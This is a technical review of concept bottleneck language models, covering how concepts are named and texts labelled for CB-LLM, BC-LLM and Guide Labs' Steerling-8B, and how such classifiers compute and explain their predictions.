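# Concept bottleneck language models for text classification and controlled generation

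## What a concept bottleneck is and how it reached language models

A concept bottleneck language model computes its output from a layer of units with human-readable names, such as "overpriced" or "sports news". Each unit's value shows how strongly it responds to a text. A reader can inspect these values to see which ideas produced a prediction, or change one by hand and see how the output changes. Researchers have built such models to sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and to write text whose subject or tone a user can set.

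The design comes from image recognition. By 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals predicted attributes first and then identities, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the two-step design with modern networks and gave it the form that later work builds on.

### The original model

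Koh and colleagues had two tasks, one of which was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. An ordinary network maps the image *x* directly to a severity grade *y*. They split the network into two parts. The first part, *g*, turns the image into *k* numbers, one for each concept on a list that people wrote beforehand, such as "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing". The second part, *f*, turns those numbers into the grade. Since *f* receives only the *k* numbers, any information the model uses from the x-ray has to pass through them, which is why they are called a "bottleneck".

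Training needs three things for every example: the image, the correct grade, and a concept label for each concept. It also needs two losses, a loss being a number that measures how wrong an output is and that training tries to shrink. In the joint version of the method, training minimises

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the names matter. With λ near zero the model is an ordinary network and its middle units can mean anything. With a very large λ the result approaches a model that learns the concepts first and then learns the grade from them.

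Concept training slightly improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another. On 36,369 x-rays with 10 concepts, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the same network without concept training. On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training the two halves separately raised the error rate to 24.0%. These are small image networks of the late 2010s, so the figures matter mainly as the first sign that the effect on accuracy depends on the task.

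In return, the bottleneck explains predictions in the vocabulary of the people who use the model and lets them correct those predictions. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that value and let *f* compute a new grade, a correction known as an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones, and two corrections per x-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A real expert would make mistakes, unlike the simulated one, and Koh and colleagues say that a firm claim about doctors and models working together would need studies with people.

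Two side results from the same experiments deserve more attention. When λ was too small (0.01 on the x-rays), replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse, because the units no longer matched the concepts they were named after, although the model could still grade x-rays. And when *f* was a weighted sum instead of a small network, correcting the concept values helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. The main text models that followed all use a weighted sum for *f*.

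Researchers also questioned early on whether concepts matched their names. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that the concepts of trained models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. A related worry is leakage, where a concept neuron carries information beyond what its name describes.

### How this differs from explaining a finished model

Most work on understanding neural networks starts after training has ended. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a concept from a finished model's internal activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents those activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A feature can help reconstruct an activation without being part of the model's computation. Madsen, Ismail and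 colleagues (2026) describe both limits in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, where they had reason to stress them because they were presenting a rival approach. But Koh and colleagues had already measured a version of the problem for probes. Linear probes on their ordinary bird network got 9% of the attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3% wrong.

A bottleneck model computes its output only from the concept values, so there is no question whether it uses them. This holds only if no other path connects the input to the output. Koh and colleagues noted that adding a direct connection would compensate for an incomplete list of concepts, but would also undermine interventions, because the connection might still carry the original value of a concept that someone has changed.

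### Where the bottleneck sits in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network revises these lists using the surrounding tokens. The resulting list at a given position is called the hidden state. It has 768 unnamed entries in RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model used in several experiments in this field.

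A final linear layer computes a score, called a logit, for each possible output. The possible outputs are the classes in a classifier, or all the tokens in the vocabulary in a model that writes text. Each output has its own set of weights, one for each entry of the hidden state. The layer multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products to get the logit. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

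Developers first pretrain a model to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for a particular job. The pretrained network that supplies the hidden state is called the backbone. The fair comparison for a bottleneck model is a black-box baseline, which is the same backbone fine-tuned on the same task without a bottleneck.

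The concept bottleneck layer goes between the hidden state and the final linear layer. It converts the hidden state into *k* activations *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, one for each concept neuron, and the final layer reads only those:

logit of a class = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ + a constant

Each term is the contribution of one named concept to one class. A reader can list the terms, sort them by size and see which concepts decided the classification. Deleting a concept means setting its term to zero.

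### From bird attributes to text

The main obstacle was labeling, because someone had to write the list of concepts and then mark every training example for each concept. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how later methods for image classifiers first reduced this annotation and then eliminated it by having a language model supply the concepts from the class names alone.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to write candidate concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to connect them to pictures. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach to ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs, using 4,505 concepts and no hand labels. The resulting model classified 71.95% of test images correctly, compared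 with 76.13% for the standard network. To keep the model readable, they gave weight to only 25 to 35 concepts in each class. This restriction explains part of the gap, since the standard network scored 74.35% under a similar one.

Labelling concepts by hand is even harder for text, because an annotator may have to read a whole document to decide on a single concept. So the first two bottlenecks for text classification, both from the autumn of 2023, relied on language models, though in rather different ways.

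*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) builds a concept bottleneck by prompting a large language model, without adding a layer to a network. Its Text Bottleneck Model prompts the language model to propose a concept, has it answer a question about that concept for each text, converts the answer to +1, 0 or −1, and fits a weighted sum to the scores. In one example, the list of concepts holds only "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review that praises both but complains of a short menu gets the same scores, (+1, +1), as a five-star review that praises everything, so no weighted sum can tell them apart. The system collects such failures and prompts for a concept that would separate the two reviews, here "menu variety". It stops after at most 30 concepts. Across 12 datasets, the result rivalled a fine-tuned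 DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model, and GPT-4 working from a few examples, but fell short of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Running cost is a drawback, since every new text needs a round of questions to a large model.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, stayed closer to the original. Their method, C³M, adds a concept layer on top of a pretrained backbone such as BERT or GPT-2 and trains it on a mixture of human and ChatGPT labels. Each concept can take three values. For example, the food in a restaurant review can be good, bad or not mentioned. Ordinary fine-tuning still usually gave the highest task scores. Among the bottleneck versions, training on the concept and task losses jointly gave the best results for both concepts and task, whereas Koh and colleagues had found that their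 training schemes performed about equally well on images.

In July 2024, the workshop paper *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) presented CB-LLM as the first concept bottleneck model for language tasks. That claim was too strong, because two such systems had appeared the previous autumn. The full version from that December, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, compares CB-LLM with both and claims only that it is the first such model to scale to large classification datasets and text generation. CB-LLM was an advance in scale. Its two largest datasets have 560,000 training texts each, about 20 times as many as C³M used, and it labels them by comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a sentence's meaning) instead of querying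 a language model about each text. Oikarinen and Weng also built the label-free image model, and CB-LLM trains its concept neurons with the same similarity measure. Later papers still compare their designs with CB-LLM. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), for instance, does so on AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes.

### Choosing a class and choosing the next word

CB-LLM's classifiers use 216 concepts to separate the four classes of AG News and 476 to separate the 14 classes of DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. That is 34 concepts per DBpedia class, which seems enough to recognise an entry about a company or a plant if the concepts are well chosen.

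A concept bottleneck is harder to use for generation than for classification, because the model must choose each token from tens of thousands or more. If the final layer reads only the concept activations, any two passages with the same activations, like the two restaurant reviews, must get the same probabilities for the next token. This matters for a classifier only when the texts belong to different classes, but it affects a generator almost everywhere. For example, "The match ended in a" and "The match ended in an" are equally about sport but need different next words. A list of topics and tones doesn't capture grammar, spelling, names, or what the previous sentence said.

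Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) described the same problem for image generation in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, noting that hair colour, eye colour and skin tone are far from enough to specify a face. They therefore added an unnamed channel beside the concepts to carry the remaining information, with an extra loss that discourages it from duplicating the named ones. Steering improved but still failed in most images when they used 40 facial attributes. Switching on a missing attribute succeeded in 23.1% of images for their version of a generative adversarial network (an image generator trained against a second network that tries to spot its fakes), compared with at most 2.9% for the conventional versions they tested.

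CB-LLM's generator, built on Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), has an unnamed channel for the same reason. So does Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, where Adebayo and Ismail continued this line of work. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026 and a technical report in August. Unlike CB-LLM, Steerling-8B has the bottleneck from the start of pretraining, and its list of named concepts is far longer. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 33,000 named concepts, but also roughly 100,000 that the model learns on its own and a residual for whatever is left over.

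A generator therefore includes by design the side connection that Koh and colleagues warned about. The final layer may depend on this connection so heavily that the named concepts have little effect on its output, so researchers need to measure whether this happens.

That leaves three questions to check against the published results. Where do the concept labels come from, given that labeling 248 concepts in each of half a million reviews by hand is impractical? How much accuracy does a model lose with the bottleneck, compared with the same backbone without it? Does setting a concept manually still change the text as intended when the model has billions of parameters and tens of thousands of concepts?

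## How concepts are named and how texts are labelled with them

Producing concept labels requires naming concepts, such as "overpriced", and deciding which training texts express them, such as which ones complain about the price. If a name is missing, the model lacks a concept it needs, as the restaurant model did before it had "menu variety". Wrong labels train a concept neuron to respond to the wrong texts, and a reader who sees only the neuron's name cannot notice the error.

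### Choosing the names

CB-LLM has the simplest procedure. Sun and colleagues prompt ChatGPT once for each class in a dataset, giving it four concepts they wrote themselves and asking for more of the same kind. For negative reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses, the four concepts are "Overpriced", "Unappetizing food", "Unprofessional service" and "broken products". In the same prompt, they list twelve subjects the reviews cover, from food to financial services, and ask for 100 other features that often appear in a negative review.

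These requests set the length of each list, which is not based on measuring how many concepts the task needs. SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, has two classes, each with four example concepts and 100 requested ones, for a total of 208. AG News has four classes with four examples and 50 requested concepts each, for a total of 216. DBpedia has fourteen classes with four examples and 30 requested concepts each, for a total of 476. For Yelp, the printed prompts would produce 208 concepts, but the paper reports 248.

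Generating the concepts takes between two and fourteen prompts, which anyone can type into ChatGPT's web page for free. Each prompt covers only one class, so every concept belongs to a class, and CB-LLM uses that class later when it labels texts.

But ChatGPT writes these lists without seeing any text from the dataset, so some concepts don't fit the texts. The dated AG News stories that Sun and colleagues print are from 2004, yet their concepts include "telecommunications and 5G technology", and 5G networks arrived about 15 years later. This concept is at the top of their classifier's explanation for a story about China extending its mobile network to remote regions. The concept matches the story's general topic, but the story can't be about 5G.

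Text Bottleneck Models draw their concept names from the data. In each round, a language model names concepts that would separate texts the current list of concepts fails to distinguish. *ClinStructor* (2025), which presents a rival method for medical notes, objects that each round requires retraining on the full dataset and that the published tests of Text Bottleneck Models used only about 250 examples.

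Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, find two other faults in this kind of search. The language model generalises from only a few misclassified texts, because it can't read many at once, and the search never revises concepts added in earlier rounds. Their method, BC-LLM (NeurIPS 2025), keeps a short list of concepts, fixed in length, and repeatedly replaces concepts on it.

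Before the search starts, a language model summarises each text in a few keyphrases, such as "diabetes". Each step then runs as follows:

1. Drop one concept from the list.
2. Take a random part of the training texts, say half, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the class from the remaining concepts and the keyphrases. The keyphrases with the largest weights point to what the list is missing.
3. Show these keyphrases to the language model and ask for candidate concepts in the form of questions. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
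4. Have the language model answer the candidate questions for every text.
5. Use the other half of the texts to decide whether a candidate replaces the dropped concept.

In the simplest version of the last step, the candidate gets in with probability

min(1, *P*(new) / *P*(old))

Here *P*(new) is the probability of the correct classes in the other half under a model fitted on the first half with the candidate on its list. *P*(old) is the same probability for the list with the old concept. A candidate that makes the correct classes more probable is always accepted. One that makes them half as probable is accepted half the time, which keeps the search from settling on the first decent list it finds. Over many steps, the search spends most of its time on the lists that the data support best.

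The language model gets only half the data because without any, most of its candidates would be irrelevant. If it had all the data, none would be left to test the candidates on, and the ratio would become 1, so every candidate would be accepted. Feng and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows without limit, the search converges on the lists that predict best, even when the language model's suggestions are poor. The proof assumes that texts are drawn independently from one source, and it gives no guarantee for a few hundred texts.

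They therefore also ran a test with a known answer. They took real hospital notes and made up an outcome for each patient that depended on five facts: whether the note mentioned alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implied that the patient was unemployed or retired. BC-LLM had to find six concepts without this information. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcome as well as a model that started with the five true concepts. It also kept several differently worded questions about smoking, because the data did not favour any one of them. So even a successful search leaves the choice of names partly arbitrary, and a single list of concepts does not show this.

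The results on real outcomes are less clear. The task was to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, using an existing risk model plus four concepts from the notes. Models were scored on how likely they were to rank a patient who came back above one who did not, and guessing would score 0.5. BC-LLM reached 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the existing model and 0.59 for a search driven by misclassified cases, like the one in Text Bottleneck Models. The test set had only 500 patients, and the confidence intervals of the two searches overlap widely (0.58 to 0.70 and 0.52 to 0.66), so the difference may be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the relevance of BC-LLM's concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and that of the other methods' concepts at 2.1 or less. The language models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

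The same paper includes a nearly direct test of naming concepts in advance, though on photographs rather than text. Across 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart, a bottleneck model with 370 concepts suggested beforehand by a language model averaged 55.5% accuracy. Taking the names from keyphrases in the training photographs raised this to 64.0%, and BC-LLM's search raised it to 68.0%. The search driven by misclassified cases averaged 53.8%, no better than the list written in advance. The datasets were small and the margins of error are wide, but the results suggest that it helps to look at the data before naming concepts.

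BC-LLM's lists typically have no more than 20 concepts, but the method still needs many queries because the language model has to answer questions about every training text at every step. Five concepts and five passes over the list require 25 queries per text, or 14 million for a dataset the size of DBpedia. The method therefore suits small datasets, such as a hospital's thousand notes, better than large ones, such as a website's half a million reviews.

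### Labelling by hand and by language model

Human labels are the natural standard for deciding which texts contain a concept. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected short restaurant reviews with human labels for four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise) and had several people check each label. They also had people rewrite reviews to change one aspect, for instance by turning praise of the service into a complaint. Comparing a model's outputs on two reviews that differ in one concept shows how much that concept affects the output, and researchers can check an explanation method's estimate against this.

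CEBaB labels each aspect with a sentiment, so one concept can take several values, as it can for Tan and colleagues. CB-LLM instead uses separate concepts for the same information, such as "Delicious food" and "Unappetizing food". This suits a layer in which each neuron stands for one short phrase, but the list of names doesn't mark the two phrases as opposites.

CEBaB has four aspects, while CB-LLM uses 248 concepts for Yelp reviews. Labelling 560,000 reviews by hand for every concept would take about 139 million judgements, even with only one annotator per label. At ten seconds each, one person working nonstop would need about 44 years.

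A language model can do the labelling, as in Text Bottleneck Models, but the number of judgements stays the same. At one call per pair of text and concept, DBpedia needs 560,000 texts × 476 concepts = 266,560,000 calls. Sun and colleagues considered this impractical. To get such labels for comparison, they had Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024, label only 1,000 texts per dataset. This took 8.8 hours for DBpedia. At the same speed, all 560,000 texts would take about 4,900 hours, or nearly seven months.

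That estimate is for one set-up. Using more machines or asking several questions at once would shorten the time. Feng and colleagues put a whole batch of candidate concepts into one query about a text. The language model still has to write an answer for each concept, so batching reduces the work but doesn't change how it grows with the length of the list.

### Labelling by similarity

CB-LLM avoids these calls with Automatic Concept Scoring (ACS). ACS runs a sentence-embedding model, written E below, on each concept name and on each training text, and compares the results:

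score of concept *c*ⱼ for text *x* = E(*c*ⱼ) · E(*x*)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product tends to be larger when the name and the text are closer in meaning. Each text gets one score for every concept on the list, and these scores are its concept labels.

Sun and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, a freely available embedding model that is tiny by the standards of language models. The saving comes mostly from the order of the work. For DBpedia, the embedding model processes 560,000 texts and 476 names once each, and the 266 million comparisons that remain are plain arithmetic. The times they measured were:

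| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | ACS, all training texts | Llama 3 8B, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 208 | 9 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Yelp | 2 | 248 | 1.6 hours | 8.1 hours |
| AG News | 4 | 216 | 15 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| DBpedia | 14 | 476 | 1.7 hours | 8.8 hours |

Per text, ACS was about 3,000 times faster on DBpedia.

ACS measures how close a whole review is to the word "Overpriced", whereas an annotator judges whether the review says that the place is overpriced. A long review that mentions the price in one sentence may therefore score low, and a review that praises the low prices may score fairly high because it is about the same subject. The scores are also continuous, which makes it easier for them to carry information that the concept's name does not cover. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not match human reasoning.

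They also state that ACS labels give better accuracy than labels from a language model, but their results are mixed. With GPT-2 as the backbone, uncorrected ACS labels gave higher accuracy than the language model's labels on all four datasets. With RoBERTa, they gave lower accuracy on three of the four, by 2.6 percentage points on SST2, 2.2 on Yelp and 0.1 on DBpedia, even though the language model had labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset. Accuracy is also an indirect test of the labels, since a classifier can be accurate even with scores that no human annotator would agree with.

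To repair the scores, CB-LLM applies Automatic Concept Correction (ACC), which uses the class that each concept came from:

corrected score = E(*c*ⱼ) · E(*x*), if this is above zero and *c*ⱼ belongs to the class of *x*

corrected score = 0, otherwise

Suppose a customer complains about the price of a haircut, and ACS gives 0.5 for "Overpriced", 0.4 for "Great value for the price" and −0.1 for "Unappetizing food" (the numbers are invented). ACC keeps the 0.5. It changes the 0.4 to zero because "Great value for the price" is on the list for positive reviews, and the −0.1 to zero because it is negative.

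ACC uses each text's correct class to label its concepts. It can do this because it only prepares training labels. The trained model has to compute a new review's concept activations from the text alone. The correction takes almost no time and raises the classifier's accuracy, but it also makes leakage possible, since the concept labels now contain information about the class.

ACC also removes correct scores. Sun and colleagues print a review that praises a restaurant's lobster tails but complains about the price, and their model classifies it as negative. If a review like this has a negative label in the training data, ACC sets its score for "Amazing flavors" to zero, the same as for a review that never mentions the food. On DBpedia, the rule sets at least 442 of the 476 scores to zero for every text. ACC doesn't correct ACS's mistakes on concepts that belong to the right class, such as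 a high score for "Overpriced" on a complaint about rude staff.

In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues build the labels with a small language model, which also avoids human labels and annotation by a large model. They add important concepts step by step until the list is complete enough for the classifier. They report that their concept neurons detect the concepts more accurately than those of competing methods.

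### Atlas, the concept library behind Steerling-8B

All these methods start from a task with a known set of classes or outcomes. A general-purpose text generator has no such set, because it has to write about everything. Madsen and colleagues looked for an existing list of concepts for Steerling-8B but found none suitable. A dictionary of 40,000 single words could not express an idea such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". The features of sparse autoencoders need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Lists like those of CB-LLM had good labels but were far too narrow.

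The Atlas pipeline reverses the usual order. It first describes a large sample of text with free-form tags, then derives a list of concepts from the tags, and finally labels the whole training corpus with those concepts.

The sample had 6.6 million documents, balanced across web pages, academic and encyclopedic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Madsen and colleagues split these into 44 million chunks, because labels for a whole document would mix several subjects. Each chunk was made of whole sentences and was about 150 tokens long for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, an open model from 2025, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For a passage on how a Pokémon game produces a rare "shiny" creature, the tags included "shiny-mechanics" for the subject, "explanatory" for the purpose, "neutral" for the tone and "streaks"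 for a minor detail.

They chose this model mainly for its reliability. Phi models got stuck in loops, and Qwen2.5-7B often returned the wrong number of fields. A 1% failure rate would have spoiled about 440,000 of the 44 million chunks.

This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many of these mean the same thing, such as "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog". Madsen and colleagues therefore grouped tags with similar embeddings, using the same embedding model as CB-LLM and a standard clustering algorithm. They had to choose the number of clusters themselves. Too few would put unrelated ideas in one cluster, and too many would spread a single idea across several. They tried values from 100 to 100,000 and settled on 80,000, because Mistral's ratings of how well the tags in a cluster fit together hardly improved beyond that.

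They then discarded about 17,000 clusters with low ratings. For each remaining cluster, they used Mistral to generate a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description, based on 50 to 100 of the cluster's tags. They merged near-duplicates in several rounds, which reduced the list from about 62,000 names to just over 33,000.

Of the 33,732 published labels, about 33,606 came from the clusters. The team drew up the rest separately, as fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups, and 8 categories related to AI alignment.

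Science makes up 38% of the library, technology and the social sciences 15% each, and medicine 8%. More than 3,700 concepts fall under mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra. Madsen and colleagues explain that these proportions follow the training data and do not reflect a judgement about which fields matter. The library covers topics in much more detail than tone, so a user who wants to change a text's tone has far fewer concepts to choose from than the library's total.

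Mistral had tagged 44 million chunks, but the full corpus has about 11 billion. To tag them all, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, the annotator, built on a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model. It turns each chunk into a list of numbers and takes the dot product with a list for each concept, as in ACS, but training adjusts the numbers to fit known examples.

Those examples include only positives. If Mistral gave a chunk a tag from the cluster for fishing techniques, the chunk counts as an example of that concept. If it did not, the chunk may have nothing to do with fishing, or Mistral may have used its dozen or so tags on other things. Each chunk lacks tags for almost all of the more than 33,000 concepts, and some of these omissions are mistakes. Ordinary training would treat every omission as a "no", and the annotator would learn to repeat the mistakes. Madsen and colleagues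 therefore combined two losses. One uses only the known positives, and the other discourages overconfident predictions for the unlabelled concepts without treating each as a definite "no". ACC, by contrast, assigns a definite zero to every concept outside the text's class.

The team trained the annotator on 2.3 million chunks, selected to give rare concepts more examples. The annotator then labelled the entire corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens. Each label applies to a whole chunk, and Steerling-8B learns during pretraining which tokens in the chunk express the concept.

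### Checking the Atlas labels

Madsen and colleagues checked the labels at each stage on a scale from 1 (the concept is absent from the chunk) to 5 (the concept is central to it). Mistral's original tags averaged 3.62, and the concepts that replaced them averaged 3.50. The annotator's predictions on 597,000 chunks it had not trained on averaged 2.94, a little below "moderately present". This last figure matters most because Steerling-8B trained on the annotator's output.

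The success rates look much better, but Madsen and colleagues count any score of at least 2 as a success, and a 2 means a weak or tangential connection, or a mere surface mention. Of the concepts that came directly from tags, 98.0% met this threshold. They defend the low bar by arguing that the pipeline should catch minor details as well as main topics, and they publish the full distribution of scores. For the annotator, they report that 95.5% of chunks averaged at least 2. This is an even easier test, since a chunk with two absent concepts and one strong one, scoring 1, 1 and 4, would pass.

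These scores also came from Mistral, the model that had written the tags, rated the clusters and named the concepts. If it applies a concept wrongly, the same mistake can appear in both the label and the check. Human ratings provide some evidence against a serious bias, since on samples of 50 chunks, people rated the tags and the concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did. But Madsen and colleagues report no human ratings for the annotator's predictions, which had the lowest scores.

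The judge was also given only the concepts that the annotator had predicted, about eight per chunk, so missing a concept that is plainly there does not affect the annotator's score. The checks therefore estimate how often a label is appropriate, but not how many labels are missing. This could be a serious problem for a rare concept, because the generator might be trained on many passages about it that lack the label.

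Madsen and colleagues were also concerned that Mistral could give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and then rate its own name highly. They tested this with people in two rounds. For each concept they collected the words that are unusually common in its chunks, using the measure

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)

which is the frequency of word *w* in chunks with concept *c*, divided by its frequency in all chunks. If a word makes up 0.1% of all words and 2% of the words in chunks labelled with the concept, its lift is 20.

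In the first round, nine people saw the typical words for 100 concepts from across the library, without the Atlas names. They wrote their own name for each concept they saw and rated how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. In 55% of the 303 responses they found a recognisable concept, in 27% they were unsure, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy. They agreed only moderately with each other. Some of the failures may be due to the word lists rather than the concepts, since technical words mean little to someone outside the field.

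The second round tested the names of only 34 concepts. Eight people rated several names for the same list of words without knowing where each name came from. Out of 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 and the names people wrote in the first round averaged 3.50. Decoy names borrowed from other concepts scored 2.72 if they had a similar embedding and 2.08 if they came from a nearby subject in the library's classification, so the raters were not simply approving anything plausible-sounding. The Atlas names beat the human names by about 0.5 points where the words formed a clear or fairly clear concept and by about 0.2 where they did not, which also counts against the idea that Mistral was inventing names at random.

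The human names were a fairly weak baseline, however, because the people who wrote them had seen only the list of words and were not necessarily experts, whereas Mistral was given dozens of tags from the cluster. The result supports using Mistral to name clusters, but the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say that it does not validate each concept individually. The raters also never saw the chunks. A name can fit a list of typical words well even if the annotator attaches it to many passages where it doesn't belong, and the only published measure of that is Mistral's average score of 2.94.

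## How a bottleneck classifier turns concept scores into a class

Once every training text has concept scores, CB-LLM can train a classifier. For example, the model assigns the class "negative" to the restaurant review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. The backbone converts the whole review into one list of numbers. The concept bottleneck layer projects this list onto 248 concept neurons, one for each Yelp concept. A ReLU function replaces every negative activation with zero. The final linear layer then computes one logit for "negative" and one for "positive" as weighted sums of the activations, and the higher logit determines the class.

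### Training the concept neurons

Sun and colleagues train the backbone and the concept bottleneck layer together, so that the activations for each text follow the same pattern as its concept scores. They measure the match with "cos cubed", a formula that Oikarinen and colleagues designed for their image model. Write *a* for the list of activations and *s* for the list of scores, each shifted and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

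similarity = (*a*³ · *s*³) / (‖*a*³‖ × ‖*s*³‖)

The cube applies to each entry separately, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, reaching 1 when the two patterns match exactly. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average similarity over all training texts.

Cubing gives the largest scores most of the influence. A score three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above it stays at 1. This suits a model that explains each prediction by its few strongest concepts, since mistakes in ranking the two hundred weak ones hardly matter.

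However, the image model and CB-LLM apply this formula to different lists. Oikarinen and colleagues take one concept at a time and compare its neuron's activations with the concept's scores across all the images, which trains the neuron to respond most strongly to the images that fit the concept best. Sun and colleagues write their objective for one text at a time and compare the text's 248 activations with its 248 concept scores. If every activation for a review doubles, the similarity stays the same. The objective therefore trains the "Overpriced" neuron to be high relative to the other neurons in a review of an expensive restaurant, but does not directly train it to be higher there than in a review of a slightly cheaper restaurant.

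Oikarinen and colleagues also checked each neuron after training and dropped every concept whose similarity on held-out images was below 0.45. CB-LLM's published procedure has no such step, so a neuron that failed to learn its concept stays in the model under its original name.

### Training the final layer

Sun and colleagues remove negative activations because their meaning is ambiguous. An activation of −1 for "Overpriced" could mean that the review never mentions the price or that it praises the price. Multiplied by a negative weight, this activation becomes positive and could count as evidence for a class, but a reader would not know what the evidence was. With the ReLU, negative activations contribute nothing, and a separate neuron, "Great value for the price", has to represent praise for the price.

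The final layer then learns its weights from the activations that remain. Training minimises

average of −log *P*(correct class) + λ × *R*(*W*)

where

*R*(*W*) = α × (sum of all |*w*|) + (1 − α) × ½ × (sum of all *w*²)

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. The second term, *R*(*W*), is the elastic net, a penalty on the weights. Its first part increases at the same rate however small a weight is, so a concept that barely helps ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The squared part mainly restrains large weights. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.0007 and α to 0.99, so the penalty consists almost entirely of the first part.

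Fewer non-zero weights mean fewer concepts for a reader to look through. The penalty had almost no effect on accuracy when GPT-2 was the backbone and the concept scores were corrected. Models with and without it had the same accuracy on three datasets and differed by 0.02 percentage points on the fourth.

Sun and colleagues finish training CB-LLM's concept neurons before they start on the final layer. They do not argue for this order, but it has two advantages. First, training the final layer cannot change what the neurons respond to. When a single loss trains everything at once, a neuron can stop matching the concept it is named after if that helps to predict the class, as happened in the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues when the concept loss had too little weight. Second, the final layer is quick to train. Oikarinen and colleagues, who also train in sequence, point out that once the earlier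 parts are fixed, only a sparse linear model remains to be fitted, which can be done efficiently. Training CB-LLM on Yelp took 9.0 hours, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. On the much smaller SST2, it took about six minutes, compared with two for fine-tuning.

The first advantage is weaker than it looks, because ACC has already put information about the class into the concept scores. Training in sequence keeps the classification loss from affecting the concept neurons, but the class information still reaches them through those scores.

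### What each concept contributes

A concept's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. The following example uses invented numbers for the three concepts that Sun and colleagues show for the lobster review. It sets all other weights and the constants to zero.

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | 2.0 | 1.5 to negative | 3.0 to negative |
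| Amazing flavors | 1.2 | 1.0 to positive | 1.2 to positive |
| Generous portion sizes | 0.8 | 0.9 to positive | 0.72 to positive |

The logit for "negative" is 3.0, and the logit for "positive" is 1.2 + 0.72 = 1.92. To get a probability, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

*P*(negative) = *e*^3.0 / (*e*^3.0 + *e*^1.92) ≈ 0.75

Setting "Overpriced" to zero lowers the "negative" logit to 0 and leaves the "positive" logit at 1.92, so the model classifies the review as positive with a probability of about 0.87. Reducing the activation to any value below 1.28 would also make the prediction positive, since the two logits are equal at 1.28 (1.28 × 1.5 = 1.92).

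A reader can do this calculation by hand because each logit is just a weighted sum of the concept neurons' activations. The contributions therefore account exactly for the last step, but not for the step before it, in which the whole backbone turns a review into an activation of 2.0.

Sun and colleagues print the model's explanation for a review in which a customer complains that a $25 haircut now costs $32 and calls the owners "money grubbing". The model classifies the review as negative, and the five largest contributions come from "Inefficient payment systems", "Excessive fees", "Excessive ads", "Low-quality materials used" and "No valet service". Only "Excessive fees" is close to the complaint, and "Overpriced" is not among the five. A user who deleted "Overpriced" to make the classifier ignore prices would leave all five contributions in place.

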